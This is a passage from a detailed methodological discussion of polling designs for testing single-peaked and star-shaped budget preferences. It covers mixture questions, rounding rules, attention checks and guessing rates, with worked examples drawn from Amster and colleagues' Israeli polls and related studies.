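A designer can get some of both advantages by pairing small weights with distant allocations. With the ideal at (30, 40, 30) and q = (0, 100, 0), even λ = 0.1 moves 6 points and gives the mixture (3, 94, 3). A reasonable rule is to discard any pair in which fewer than 5 points change category or the mixture is within 5 points of the ideal. Five of the ten rows in the table would fail this rule, those at 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The row at 0.6 fails because its q is only 10 points from the ideal, so a pair can fail even with a sensible λ when q is close.

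### Drawing the random allocation

Amster and colleagues call q a random vector but don't specify its distribution. Because the definition covers every q, any distribution that can reach the whole triangle would work in principle, but the choice affects how hard the questions are and which budgets they cover.

A natural method is to pick two random cut points between 0 and 100 and use the three lengths as the shares, which makes every allocation equally likely. About half of the draws (51%) leave some category with less than 10% of the budget, and 28% leave one with less than 5%. Many questions would then be about whether to give more money to a nearly abolished ministry. Most people would say yes, whatever they think about the moderate budgets that a vote is likely to produce. Drawing three random numbers and dividing each by their total instead gives fewer extreme budgets and more that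 are close to an even split.

Respondents with different ideals get questions of different difficulty. Someone with the ideal (90, 5, 5) is far from most random allocations, so their options differ a lot, while someone with (35, 35, 30) often gets two similar options. To compare respondents fairly, the pollster can fix the distance from the random allocation q to the ideal and randomise only the direction.

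Allocations very near the ideal cause a different problem, because people enter round numbers. Suppose a person's real ideal is (33, 33, 34) and they enter (35, 35, 30). If q is (33, 32, 35) and λ is 0.5, the mixture is (34, 33.5, 32.5). The mixture is 3 points from the real ideal in ℓ1 distance and q is only 2, so a person who ranks allocations by that distance chooses q, even though their preferences are star-shaped.

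A mixture question could instead draw q from moderate changes to the current budget. This idea comes from a choice experiment on public spending in the UK, in which Barnes, Blumenau and Lauderdale took the summaries that taxpayers receive as a baseline and offered bundles of changes to spending and taxation that left the deficit unchanged. One of their reasons was that the public has a limited understanding of what the government spends now. In a mixture question, the options would look like real proposals, and the answers would apply to the region where real decisions happen. But they would provide no information about the rest of the triangle, and a respondent whose ideal was close to the current budget would get pairs that hardly differ.

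The published algorithm draws a new q for each weight, so ten questions cover ten directions. Using the same q for several weights covers fewer directions but shows where on a line a preference turns. For Dana, the questions with q = (0, 100) would show that the turn lies between λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.8, where the clinic's share reaches 40.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose a person always answers according to their preference, and that preference violates single-peakedness on a tenth of the questions the algorithm could generate. The chance that n questions all miss the violation is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten questions, 12% for twenty and 4% for thirty. Ten questions can therefore detect someone who violates single-peakedness often, but they are a weak check on someone who violates it only in one corner of the triangle.

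We can work out Dana's case exactly for a poll with two categories in which q is equally likely to give the clinic any share from 0 to 100. She chooses q when the mixture gives the clinic less than 40, which happens when q gives it less than (40 − 50λ)/(1 − λ).

| λ | Dana chooses q if it gives the clinic less than | Chance of that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38.9 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 35.7 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30% |
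| 0.7 | 16.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 or 0.9 | never | 0% |

Over the ten questions, Dana chooses q about 2.5 times on average, and she has a 5% chance of never choosing it. So a poll in which 75% of answers favor the mixture could come from a population made up entirely of people like Dana. It could equally come from people with star-shaped preferences who answer carelessly, and telling the two apart requires screening and scoring.

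Answering more questions takes more attention. A pollster limited to ten questions per person can still learn about a population by varying the questions between people, but can't tell which individuals satisfy the property.

### Rounding to multiples of 5

Exact mixtures often contain awkward numbers, as in (31.5, 38.5, 30). Amster and colleagues used exact mixtures in a first poll but suspected that such numbers might bias the answers, so they ran a second poll with rounded mixtures. The current algorithm works as follows.

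1. Round each entry of the mixture to the nearest multiple of 5. An entry exactly halfway goes to the even multiple, so 32.5 becomes 30 (six fives) and not 35 (seven).
2. If the entries no longer sum to 100, change the largest one until they do.

In the published example, the ideal is (50, 30, 20), the random allocation q is (23, 35, 42) and λ is 0.5. The mixture (36.5, 32.5, 31) rounds to (35, 30, 30) in multiples of five. This sums to 95, so the largest entry goes up to 40 and the respondent sees (40, 30, 30). The October 2025 version first rounded every category but the last to whole numbers and gave the last one the remainder, then rounded to fives.

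Rounding can spoil the question in four ways. The cases below are calculations from the printed rules, not findings of Amster and colleagues.

The rounded mixture can equal q. With the ideal (30, 40, 30), q = (20, 60, 20) and λ = 0.1, the mixture (21, 58, 21) rounds to (20, 60, 20). The respondent then has to choose between two identical budgets, and the software records the choice as evidence. The same thing happens in the λ = 0.2 row of the table above. Of the 230 allocations in steps of five other than this ideal, the rule turns 90 (39%) into a question with two identical options at λ = 0.1. The printed algorithm does not discard such pairs.

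At the other end, the rounded mixture can equal the ideal. In the rows for λ = 0.8 and 0.9, (28, 40, 32) and (31.5, 38.5, 30) both round to (30, 40, 30). At λ = 0.9 this happens for 117 of the 230 allocations. The respondent then chooses between their ideal and another allocation, which checks whether they are paying attention but not whether they consider a partial move towards the ideal an improvement. Rounding therefore leaves only six useful questions out of the ten in the table.

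Worse, the rounded mixture can be farther from the ideal than q. Let the ideal be (10, 50, 40), q = (13, 43, 44) and λ = 0.1. The exact mixture is (12.7, 43.7, 43.6), which rounds to (15, 45, 45), a total of 105. Two entries tie for the largest, and the printed rule does not specify which one to change. If the software changes the first, the respondent sees (15, 40, 45).

| Category | Ideal | q | Exact mixture | Rounded mixture |
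|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 13 | 12.7 | 15 |
| Second | 50 | 43 | 43.7 | 40 |
| Third | 40 | 44 | 43.6 | 45 |

The rounded mixture is farther from the ideal than q in every category. A person with coordinatewise single-peaked preferences must choose q, but the software counts that answer as a violation. If the software changes the third entry instead, the result is (15, 45, 40), which is nearer to the ideal than q in two categories and farther in one.

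This failure can occur only when q is not in multiples of 5. The printed algorithm rounds only the mixture, and its example uses (23, 35, 42), although Amster and colleagues say elsewhere that they rounded all allocations to multiples of 5 to spare respondents effort. If the software also rounds q and there are three categories, the rounded mixture can be farther from the ideal than q only in a category where q already equals the ideal. For example, with the ideal (15, 40, 45), q = (10, 45, 45) and λ = 0.5, the rule produces (10, 40, 50), which matches the ideal in the second category but moves the third from 45 to 50.

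Even when both allocations are in multiples of 5 and the rounded mixture is nearer the ideal than q, it may lie off the straight line from q to the ideal. Star-shapedness then doesn't predict which one the respondent prefers. Suppose Noa's ideal is 40% for the centre and 30% for each outer district, and her disutility is the distance of the centre's share from 40 plus three times the gap between the two districts. These preferences are star-shaped. Give her q = (10, 45, 45) and λ = 0.1. The exact mixture is (13, 43.5, 43.5), which she prefers to q. Rounding gives (15, 45, 45), which sums to 105, and lowering the first of the two largest entries to restore the total gives (15, 40, 45). Her disutility is 30 for q and 25 + 3 × 5 = 40 for the rounded option, so she chooses q, and the poll wrongly records a violation of star-shapedness. In effect, rounding turns the question into a rough test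 of coordinatewise single-peakedness.

Using round numbers only for the mixture could also bias answers toward it. Some respondents probably find (40, 30, 30) more natural than (23, 35, 42) whatever their ideal, and would choose the mixture more often for that reason. In the poll with exact mixtures, the same habit could favor q, since a round q such as (20, 60, 20) would appear beside (21, 58, 21).

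### Questions that need no rounding

The simplest way to avoid rounding is to use allocations that are already round. The question writer can choose a step whose entries are multiples of 5 and sum to zero, then add it to the ideal one, two and three times. From (30, 40, 30), the step (5, −10, 5) gives (35, 30, 35), (40, 20, 40) and (45, 10, 45). All three lie exactly on a line from the ideal, so any two of them make a proper mixture question.

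| Farther option, q | Nearer option | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|
| (45, 10, 45) | (40, 20, 40) | 1/3 |
| (40, 20, 40) | (35, 30, 35) | 1/2 |
| (45, 10, 45) | (35, 30, 35) | 2/3 |

The weight on the ideal is 1 − k/n, where the farther option is n steps from the ideal and the nearer one is k steps away. The pollster records whatever weight each pair has instead of using a fixed list from 0.1 to 0.9. Some weights are impossible when every amount must be a multiple of 5. For λ = 0.1, each category in q would have to match the ideal or differ from it by at least 50 points. If the ideal is (30, 40, 30), no q other than the ideal itself meets this condition, because no category has 50 points to lose.

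If whole percentages are good enough, there is more freedom. When p and q are both in multiples of 5, the weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 always give whole percentages. When p and q differ by a multiple of 10 on every item, all nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 do. Showing exact mixtures is also defensible, since consistency in the two polls by Amster and colleagues was nearly the same with rounding as without.

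A pollster who has to round should add three things to the algorithm:

- a check that discards a pair if the rounded mixture equals q or the ideal, or is farther from the ideal than q in any category;
- a fixed or random rule for ties between the largest entries, written down in advance;
- a record of the two allocations that the respondent actually saw, so that the analysis can recompute the weight.

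The last check matters because rounding can change the weight considerably. For q = (60, 15, 25) and λ = 0.5, the exact mixture (45, 27.5, 27.5) rounds to (40, 30, 30). The rounded option is 10 points from the ideal instead of 15, so it is two thirds of the way from q to the ideal, not half. Sorting answers by the intended λ would put this one in the wrong group. The check does not solve the problem for people like Noa, so results from rounded questions are best described as results about budgets that are nearer to the ideal category by category.

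### What the answers leave open

Even a perfect set of mixture questions compares only allocations on the same line to the ideal. For the ideal (30, 40, 30), no mixture question compares (50, 30, 20) with (20, 30, 50). Two random allocations almost never lie on one line to the ideal, so these questions leave out nearly every comparison a person could face. The omitted comparisons also matter most when other people's votes change a budget, since nothing makes the budget move straight toward anyone's ideal.

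The answers also can't show a person's preferences over the allocations between the two options. A person may prefer the mixture to q and still dislike some of the allocations in between, as Dana does when q is (0, 100) and the mixture is (45, 55). Testing several points on one line narrows the gaps where a dip could go undetected but can't eliminate them.

The answers also don't favour one utility model over another, because all six models in the earlier tables predict the mixture ten times out of ten. To distinguish the models, a poll has to offer allocations that lie in different directions from the ideal.

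## Other questions that test the shape of budget preferences

Questions that compare budgets in different directions from a person's ideal can show how that person trades one category off against another. Amster and colleagues wrote several of these for their Israeli polls, and others come from research on lotteries, opinion surveys and online voting.

### Moving money between two categories

A near/far question tests coordinatewise single-peakedness, the condition that a budget improves whenever at least one category moves closer to its ideal amount and no category moves farther from its ideal or crosses it. Amster and colleagues generate the pairs in four steps.

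1. The computer draws a random allocation, the far option.
2. It finds the category with the largest excess over its ideal amount and the category with the largest shortfall.
3. It moves money from the first to the second. The most it could move without overshooting is the smaller of the two gaps, and it moves a fraction λ of that amount. (Here λ is not a weight on the ideal, and the result is usually not a mixture.)
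4. It rounds the result, the near option, to multiples of 5, and discards the pair if the two options have become identical.

For the ideal (40, 30, 30) and the far option (5, 55, 40), with λ = 0.2, the gaps are as follows.

| Category | Ideal | Far option | Gap | Near option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 5 | 35 below | 10 |
| Second | 30 | 55 | 25 above | 50 |
| Third | 30 | 40 | 10 above | 40 |

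The smaller of 25 and 35 is 25, and a fifth of that is 5, so the near option is (10, 50, 40). The worked text accompanying the pseudo-code also includes the third category's gap of 10. The smallest gap is then 10, so the shift is only 2 points, which gives (7, 53, 40) and rounds back to the far option.

Star-shapedness does not rank these two budgets, so the question can catch people whom mixture questions never catch. One example is Noa, who wants 40% for the centre and 30% for each outer district and cares most about equal treatment of the districts. If her far option is (60, 20, 20) and λ = 0.5, the computer moves 5 points from the centre to one district and offers (55, 25, 20). She chooses the far option because her disutility is 20 there and 15 + 3 × 5 = 30 at the computer's offer.

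Any coordinatewise improvement breaks down into transfers from one overfunded category to one underfunded category, so two-category transfers are enough to test the whole condition. But the algorithm always moves money from the category with the largest excess to the one with the largest shortfall, which is the transfer a respondent is most likely to welcome. Choosing the overfunded and underfunded categories at random would make the test harder. In the example, it would sometimes produce (10, 55, 35), which takes the money from the third category and leaves the second with 55.

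People with Leontief preferences will sometimes have to guess, because the two options can tie. For example, with the ideal (60, 30, 10), the far option (40, 55, 5) and λ = 0.5, the near option is (50, 45, 5), and both options give the third category half its ideal amount.

As with mixture questions, the last step can move a category away from its ideal amount. Rounding the transfer to a multiple of 5 before moving any money avoids this because the total never changes.

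### Checking that a ranking survives mixing

Peak-linearity requires that if a person prefers one budget to another, mixing both with their ideal budget in the same proportion doesn't change the preference. To test this, Amster and colleagues start with three budgets that give one category 80 and the others 10 each. They avoid zeros because people may react differently to them. Respondents compare the three budgets in pairs, then do the same for the mixtures at each of three weights, for twelve questions in all. These are the budgets for the ideal (40, 30, 30).

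| Weight on the ideal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10, 80) | (10, 80, 10) | (80, 10, 10) |
| 0.25 | (17.5, 15, 67.5) | (17.5, 67.5, 15) | (70, 15, 15) |
| 0.5 | (25, 20, 55) | (25, 55, 20) | (60, 20, 20) |
| 0.75 | (32.5, 25, 42.5) | (32.5, 42.5, 25) | (50, 25, 25) |

Someone who ranks C over A over B in the top row must do so in every row, unless their priorities depend on how far the budget is from their ideal. Ranking A over C in the bottom row would show that they do. The algorithm's pseudo-code puts the weight λ on the ideal, but the worked example and the discussion of the published results put it on the lopsided budget, so a λ of 0.25 in one is 0.75 in the other.

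The design also checks whether a person's answers form a ranking. Three pairwise questions about budgets A, B and C allow eight patterns of answers. Six are rankings and two are cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mixture questions cannot reveal a cycle, because each one uses a new pair of budgets.

With these starting budgets, the test cannot detect that preferences based on Kullback–Leibler divergence are not peak-linear. A person with such preferences will pass whatever their ideal, unless two categories have the same ideal amount and the person guesses inconsistently between them. The three budgets in each row differ only in which category gets a fixed extra sum, e. Giving e to a category with ideal share pᵢ and current share mᵢ improves the score by pᵢ ln(1 + e/mᵢ). For these budgets, that gain is always larger for a category with a larger ideal share, so the ranking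 is the same in every row.

A better pair for detecting such people has one budget that nearly eliminates a category and one that doesn't. With the same ideal, the divergence is 0.324 for (55, 40, 5) and 0.239 for (15, 25, 60), so the person prefers the second. Moving each budget halfway to the ideal gives (47.5, 35, 17.5) and (27.5, 27.5, 45), with divergences of 0.047 and 0.054, so the person now prefers the first.

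### Pairs on which two models disagree

To find out which formula best describes a respondent, a pollster needs pairs of budgets that the formulas rank in opposite orders. The algorithm of Amster and colleagues takes two formulas and the respondent's ideal budget, and searches for the pairs whose rankings differ most clearly between the two.

1. List every budget in multiples of 5 that gives each category at least some minimum amount.
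2. Score every budget under both models.
3. Replace each model's scores with ranks, scaled so that its worst budget gets 0 and its best gets 1. This makes the models comparable, since one may measure distance in points and another a ratio.
4. Keep the pairs that the two models rank in opposite orders. For each pair, work out how far apart its budgets are in each model's ranking, and record the smaller of the two gaps.
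5. Ask about the ten pairs with the largest recorded gaps.

Using the smaller gap means that a pair scores high only if both models predict a clear preference. A pair with a gap of 0.8 under one model and 0.02 under the other scores only 0.02. This low score is appropriate because a person who followed the second model would hardly care which budget they got.

With the ideal (40, 30, 30), the algorithm might pair (55, 35, 10) with (20, 15, 65). Their ℓ1 distances from the ideal are 40 and 70, and their Leontief scores are 0.33 and 0.5. (The published example swaps the two Leontief scores.) A person who cares about the total amount out of place chooses (55, 35, 10), and a person who cares about the category that gets the smallest fraction of its ideal amount chooses (20, 15, 65). The pair's score is 0.34, so the two budgets are at least a third of the list apart under each model.

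Amster and colleagues point out that they chose the pairs to maximise disagreement, so a model that does badly on these questions might still predict most everyday choices well.

Every answer also agrees with one of the two models, even if the person follows neither. Noa has a disutility of 90 for (55, 35, 10) and 170 for (20, 15, 65), so she would look like a supporter of ℓ1 on this question. The algorithm also does not ensure that the ten pairs differ from one another. Since the second and third categories have the same ideal amount here, swapping their amounts gives (55, 10, 35) against (20, 65, 15), which has the same score. A designer could fix this by skipping any pair that closely resembles one already chosen.

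The number of pairs to search grows quickly with the number of categories. If every category gets at least 5, there are 171 possible budgets with three categories, 969 with four and 3,876 with five. Five categories therefore give about 7.5 million pairs of budgets. Amster and colleagues avoid checking them all by guessing a minimum gap, counting how many pairs exceed it, and adjusting the guess until about ten do.

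### Averaging two budgets that both miss the ideal

If a person's preferences are convex, the average of two budgets is never worse than both of them. A pollster can test this with two questions, offering a choice between the average and each original budget in turn. If the person rejects the average both times, their answers violate convexity.

Suppose the ideal is (40, 30, 30) and the two budgets are (50, 20, 30) and (40, 10, 50), whose average is (45, 15, 40).

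| Budget | ℓ1 distance | Leontief score | Sum of square roots of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 20, 30) | 20 | 0.67 | 6.32 |
| (40, 10, 50) | 40 | 0.33 | 8.94 |
| Average: (45, 15, 40) | 30 | 0.5 | 9.27 |

People who use ℓ1 distance or Leontief utility rank the average in the middle. Someone whose disutility is the sum of the square roots of the gaps ranks it last, but meets the other three conditions and would pass every test described so far.

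The test can mislead if the budgets are chosen badly. If the second budget were (40, 20, 40), the average would be (45, 20, 35), and all three would be at ℓ1 distance 20 from the ideal. A person with ℓ1 preferences would be guessing, and would reject the average both times with probability 1/4. Budgets on opposite sides of the ideal make the opposite mistake likely, because their average can be so close to the ideal that even people with non-convex preferences choose it.

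Economists have run experiments of this kind with lotteries. A lottery over three prizes divides 100% of probability among them, so it is a point in the same triangle as a budget. Under expected utility theory, the value of a mixture of two lotteries is the weighted average of their values, so nobody should strictly prefer a mixture to both lotteries. In Feldman and Rehbeck's *Revealing a preference for mixtures* (2022), subjects chose from a continuous range of mixtures, and many chose mixtures in ways that expected utility rules out. Strictly convex preferences could explain such choices.

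People may also choose a mixture because they can't decide. In a similar experiment, Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* found that 75% to 80% of the true mixtures people chose were consistent with stochastic choice, in which a person offered the same two options sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. A respondent who can't decide between two budgets may likewise see their average as a safe compromise. Choosing the average is therefore weak evidence of convexity, while two answers against the average are harder to explain away.

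The conclusion can also depend on what else the researcher assumes. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) tests lottery choices by 103 subjects, who first chose between two lotteries and then among mixtures of them. If the only other requirement is that people prefer better chances of better prizes, the same 100 subjects fit with or without convexity. If people must also dislike added risk, and the test ignores up to two of each subject's choices, 72 subjects fit without convexity and 57 with it.

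Budgets spread over two years provide a related test. Amster and colleagues offer someone with the ideal (30, 30, 40) a choice between two plans:

- the ideal budget in one year and (10, 40, 50) in the other;
- (20, 40, 40) in one year and (20, 30, 50) in the other.

The two plans differ from the ideal by the same total amount, but the first puts the whole difference in one year. Two opening questions screen out people who want the years to balance each other, because the test assumes that a person judges each year separately and adds up the results.

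This resembles a convexity test, but it measures how fast a person's dissatisfaction grows with distance from their ideal budget. Someone whose disutility is the ℓ2 distance adds 0 and 24.5 for the first plan and 14.1 and 14.1 for the second, and so prefers the first. Someone whose disutility is the squared distance compares 600 with 400 and prefers the second. Both people have convex preferences and rank all single-year budgets identically, so no question about a single year can tell them apart.

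### Priced surveys

In all the designs that start from a stated ideal, that ideal may be wrong, because the respondent may have typed round numbers or not thought very hard. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, uses a person's choices to work out whether any ideal could explain them and, if so, where it would have to be.

Seror asked 469 French respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that policies should support disadvantaged groups and, separately, that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy. After answering freely, respondents answered both questions again in 19 rounds. Each round gave each question a weight, and the weighted sum of the two answers had to equal a fixed number. With weights of 2 and 1 and a sum of 16, for example, the answers x and y must satisfy 2x + y = 16, so raising the first answer by one point lowers the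 second by two. Two linked sliders kept the answers on this line.

Seror measures cost from different corners of the answer square in different rounds, because measuring only from (0, 0) would show trade-offs from only one direction. When cost is measured from (10, 10), lower answers cost more. The computer sets the sum to the cost of the respondent's free answer minus 4, with a minimum of 3, so lines from different corners fall on different sides of that answer.

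Suppose a respondent's free answer is (7, 6) and she chooses (5, 6) on the line 2x + y = 16. Her ideal can't be (8, 3), because moving along the line to (6, 4) would have brought both answers closer to it. By the same reasoning, her ideal must be either at least 5 on the first question and at least 6 on the second, or at most 5 on the first and at most 6 on the second. Two more hypothetical choices narrow down her ideal further.

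| Corner | Prices | Line | Choice | What the ideal must satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 2x + y = 16 | (5, 6) | x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 6, or x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 6 |
| (10, 10) | 1 and 2 | (10 − x) + 2(10 − y) = 7 | (7, 8) | x ≥ 7 and y ≥ 8, or x ≤ 7 and y ≤ 8 |
| (0, 10) | 1 and 2 | x + 2(10 − y) = 11 | (5, 7) | x ≥ 5 and y ≤ 7, or x ≤ 5 and y ≥ 7 |

Apart from a few points where x is exactly 5, the only ideals that fit all three choices have x between 5 and 7 and y between 6 and 7.

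The choices must also be consistent with one another. Seror tests this by extending a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, who showed that a shopper's choices at different prices fit some concave, increasing utility function exactly when a finite list of inequalities has a solution. (Concave means that each further step in a given direction adds no more utility than the one before.) Seror adds the unknown ideal to the list as an extra point with the highest utility. This alone would not test anything, because any data would fit a person who likes all answers equally. So Seror also requires that, at every choice, utility rise towards the ideal on each question.

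Any concave, single-peaked utility function satisfies these conditions, so violating them is evidence that a person's utility function is not both concave and single-peaked. Satisfying them does not prove single-peakedness, because they apply only at the points a person chose. The test also assumes concavity, so the person with square-root disutility could fail it despite having single-peaked preferences.

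Few people are perfectly consistent over 19 rounds, so Seror reports a consistency index, the largest share of rounds that a single ideal can explain. The mean was 0.82, and 6% of respondents scored 1. Simulated random answers never scored 1, but this does not show how far 0.82 is above a typical random score. For the median respondent, the ideals that explained the most rounds covered less than 1% of the possible answers. These ideals fall near the free answer, probably partly because that answer determined where the lines went.

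Respondents could agree fully with both statements in the French questions, so those questions were not about a budget. A budget version could have respondents move a slider along a line across the triangle of allocations, for example from (70, 0, 30) to (0, 35, 65), and pick the point they like best. Repeating this with several lines at different angles would narrow down each respondent's ideal allocation in the same way, and the pollster could compare the result with the ideal the respondent typed in.

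### Changing a budget in small steps

Garg, Kamble and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Local Voting for Collective Decision-making in Continuous Spaces*, ask each participant to change the current budget to the one they like best within a small distance of it, rather than to compare budgets. Later participants start from the changed budget, and the permitted distance shrinks over time until the budget settles.

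They tried this on the US federal budget with over 2,000 workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers adjusted sliders for defence, for healthcare, for transportation, science and education combined, and for income tax. The total was not fixed, and the screen showed the resulting deficit. The experiment compared three ways of limiting a step. With a limit of $20 billion, for example, the rules would work like this:

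- under the ℓ1 rule, all the changes together may add up to $20 billion;
- under the ℓ2 rule, the squares of the changes may add up to 20², which allows $10 billion on each of the four items;
- under the ℓ∞ rule, every item may change by up to $20 billion.

Garg and colleagues ran each rule with three separate groups of workers and different starting budgets to see whether the outcome depended on chance. Under the ℓ∞ rule, all six runs reached the same budget. On every item except healthcare, that budget was almost exactly the median of the ideal amounts a separate group had stated. Under the ℓ1 and ℓ2 rules, different runs reached different budgets.

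Their theory predicts this pattern for the ℓ∞ rule if each person's utility is a sum of separate concave functions, one for each item. Noa's preferences don't have this form, because how much she wants for the north depends on what the south gets. The result suggests that such links between items were not strong enough to keep the budget from settling. However, broad items like defence and healthcare give people less reason to insist on equal treatment than two neighbouring districts do.

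Responses under the ℓ∞ rule also show where people are indifferent. Changing one item doesn't reduce the allowance for the others, so a worker whose ideal for defence is out of reach should move defence as far as the rule permits. Many moved it only a little, or not at all. Even among workers who wrote longer explanations of their choices, only about 40% used the full allowance on an item that was far from their ideal. On average, workers moved the two items they cared about most 74% of the permitted distance, compared with 61% for the two they cared about least. Garg and colleagues conclude that people are roughly indifferent over large ranges, even when they name a single ideal.

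If that is right, many preferences have flat stretches, which strict single-peakedness forbids and the weaker definition allows. In a poll without an "equally good" button, people would be guessing when they answered questions inside such a stretch. However, the ideals that determine which items count as far away came from sliders that started at the 2016 budget, and the most common answer on every item was that starting value. Some workers may have stopped early because they were unsure of their ideal or reluctant to drag a slider to its limit, not because they found the budgets equally good.

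Small steps could also expose a preference with two peaks. Dana wants 50% for a clinic but thinks any clinic money below 40% is wasted. If the current budget gives the clinic 20% and she can move it by up to 10 points, she will lower it to 10%, away from her ideal. If she could move it by up to 30 points, she would raise it to 50%, and her answer would be consistent with a single peak. A pollster who wants to find people like Dana should therefore keep the steps short, start from several budgets, and ask for the ideal separately.

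## Screening respondents and scoring their answers

Nearly all the questions so far are based on an ideal budget that the respondent types in, and the score is the number of answers that fit it. A published figure such as "75% of respondents were consistent" therefore depends on which respondents the pollster excluded and on how high a person could score without considering their preferences.

### Running the poll

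Amster and colleagues recruited respondents through an internet panel company, aiming for a representative sample of Israeli voters. The company pays people in points exchangeable for money, based on a poll's expected length. Some polls asked about the national budget, with ministries such as defence, education and health as the categories, and others asked about a city's budget.

The respondent first types an amount for each category. If the amounts don't add up to 100, a "Rescale" button adjusts them. In one published screenshot, the entries are 91 for educational institutions, 4 for people in need and 1 for cultural events, which total 96. Proportional scaling would give 94.8, 4.2 and 1.0, but the button must return multiples of 5 and gives (90, 5, 5). Unless the respondent corrects this, culture gets five times the amount they typed, and the software builds every later question around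 that number.

Amster and colleagues require a respondent's ideal budget to fund at least two categories because they regard all other ideals as degenerate. That is true for comparing utility models, but mixture questions also work with an ideal of (100, 0, 0), so a pollster who cares about single-issue voters could include them. Some polls need a stricter filter. For example, one test of whether people treat two categories alike works only for respondents whose ideal gives both the same amount.

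Most of the polls had three categories. Amster and colleagues used four to compare utility models, because some models were too similar to tell apart with three. They also ran some polls with five.

Because the order within each pair is random, a person who always clicks on the left option scores about five out of ten on average. Without the random order, they could get ten out of ten or none, depending on which side the software put the mixture. A "no preference" button would identify indifferent people, who now have to guess, but it would also give bored respondents an easy way through the poll.

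### The ideals people type in

The most common ideal was (40, 30, 30), with 321 responses, followed by (50, 25, 25) with 199 and (60, 20, 20) with 104. The twelve most common three-category ideals account for 1,054 responses, at least 37% of all responses to three-category polls. All twelve give two categories the same amount, although only 30 of the 228 splits that the form accepts do so.

Equal division was also popular, and was the most common ideal with four categories (60 responses) and with five (53). A budget can't be split equally among three categories in multiples of 5, but 165 responses gave the closest split, (35, 35, 30) in any order. The 1/N rule is economists' name for this habit of spreading money evenly over whatever options are offered.

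Some of these respondents surely want (40, 30, 30), while others probably just typed round numbers. The order of the list may also matter. Respondents entered (40, 30, 30) about five times as often as (30, 40, 30) and nearly nine times as often as (30, 30, 40). Defence comes first in the published screenshots of the national poll. If that order is fixed, we can't tell from the counts whether respondents favour defence or tend to give the most to whatever is listed first. Shuffling the categories would be an easy fix.

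### Attention checks that offer the respondent's own ideal

Each respondent also gets two attention checks, which are pairs where one option is the ideal they just entered. In a published example, someone whose ideal is (40, 20, 40) must choose between it and (40, 10, 50). Anyone who picks (40, 10, 50) is excluded from the analysis, receives a reduced payment and can't take part in later polls.

Many people fail the checks. In the table below, an observation is one person taking one poll. The last column shows how many guessers would remain if inattentive people chose at random and everyone else passed both checks.

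| Categories | Observations | Failed a check | Share excluded | Guessers among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,845 | 886 | 31.1% | 15% |
| 4 | 1,592 | 691 | 43.4% | 26% |
| 5 | 725 | 346 | 47.7% | 30% |

With only two checks, a guesser passes both with probability 1/4. If only guessers fail, the excluded 31.1% of the sample are three quarters of all the guessers. The remaining quarter, 10.4% of the original sample, is still in the data and makes up 15% of the people who passed. Attentive people sometimes fail too, so the real shares are probably lower.

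The rows add up to 5,162 observations, of which 1,923 failed and 3,239 passed. The body of the paper's latest version gives the same totals, from 67 polls, but its abstract gives 82 polls with 3,408 observations, of which 1,778 passed. One set of figures can't simply be an update of the other, because the abstract has more polls but fewer observations. An earlier version, based on about half as many observations, had somewhat higher exclusion rates (36.4%, 47.8% and 50.0%).

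A more serious difficulty is that an attention check offers the same choice as a mixture question with λ = 1, between q and the respondent's stated ideal. Anyone who sincerely prefers q violates star-shapedness, but the screening removes them before scoring starts. For example, a respondent might type (40, 20, 40) in a hurry, see (40, 10, 50), and realise that health should get more. They would fail the check because they entered the wrong ideal, even though they were paying attention.

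The checks don't remove everyone whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Dana, who wants half the budget for a clinic and thinks any clinic money below 40% is wasted, passes easily because she likes her ideal best. But the checks favour people who compare each option with their stated ideal at the top of the screen, and that habit also earns ten out of ten on the mixture questions. The penalty encourages the habit, because a panel member who has learned that failing costs them money has a good reason to pick whatever looks most like their stated ideal.

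In the main poll on star-shapedness, 63 of the 84 respondents who passed the checks (75%) chose the mixture at least nine times out of ten. If we count excluded respondents as failures, and assume that this poll excluded 31.1% of its respondents, as the three-category polls did overall, the share falls to 0.75 × 0.689, or about 52%. This figure is pessimistic, since some of the excluded people must have sensible preferences and short attention spans. But careless people also vote, and a voting rule has to handle their ballots.

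Guessers who passed the screening have the opposite effect, because they almost never get nine right. If they made up 15% of the 84, the share among the other respondents would be about 88%.

Amster and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 83% around the 75%, using a method due to the statistician Edwin Wilson. If r is the observed share, n the number of people and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

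(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1−r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval contains every candidate true share that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error calculated from the candidate share. The textbook interval calculates it from the observed share, which is a problem in small polls when that share is near 0% or 100%. In a poll of 32 people, none chose the option that Leontief utility favours in all ten questions. The textbook interval around 0% has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 11%.

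Both 52% and 88% lie outside the interval for the 75%. That interval reflects only the random variation from sampling these 84 people from everyone who would have passed the checks.

A better check, which doesn't use the ideal, would be to repeat some questions later in the poll with the two options swapped. Anyone with a settled preference passes, whatever its shape and however badly they entered their ideal, while a guesser passes each repeat half the time. Repeats also separate Dana from a careless person with star-shaped preferences. In a two-category poll, she chooses the mixture in about 75% of the questions, and so does someone who slips on a quarter of them. But Dana always answers a repeated question the same way, while the careless person gives opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

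### What a guesser would score

Researchers also usually compare scores with those expected from people who choose at random, for whom all 1,024 patterns of answers to ten questions are equally likely.

| Wrong answers allowed | Minimum score | Chance that a guesser reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1/1,024 = 0.1% |
| 1 | 9 | 11/1,024 = 1.1% |
| 2 | 8 | 56/1,024 = 5.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 176/1,024 = 17.2% |

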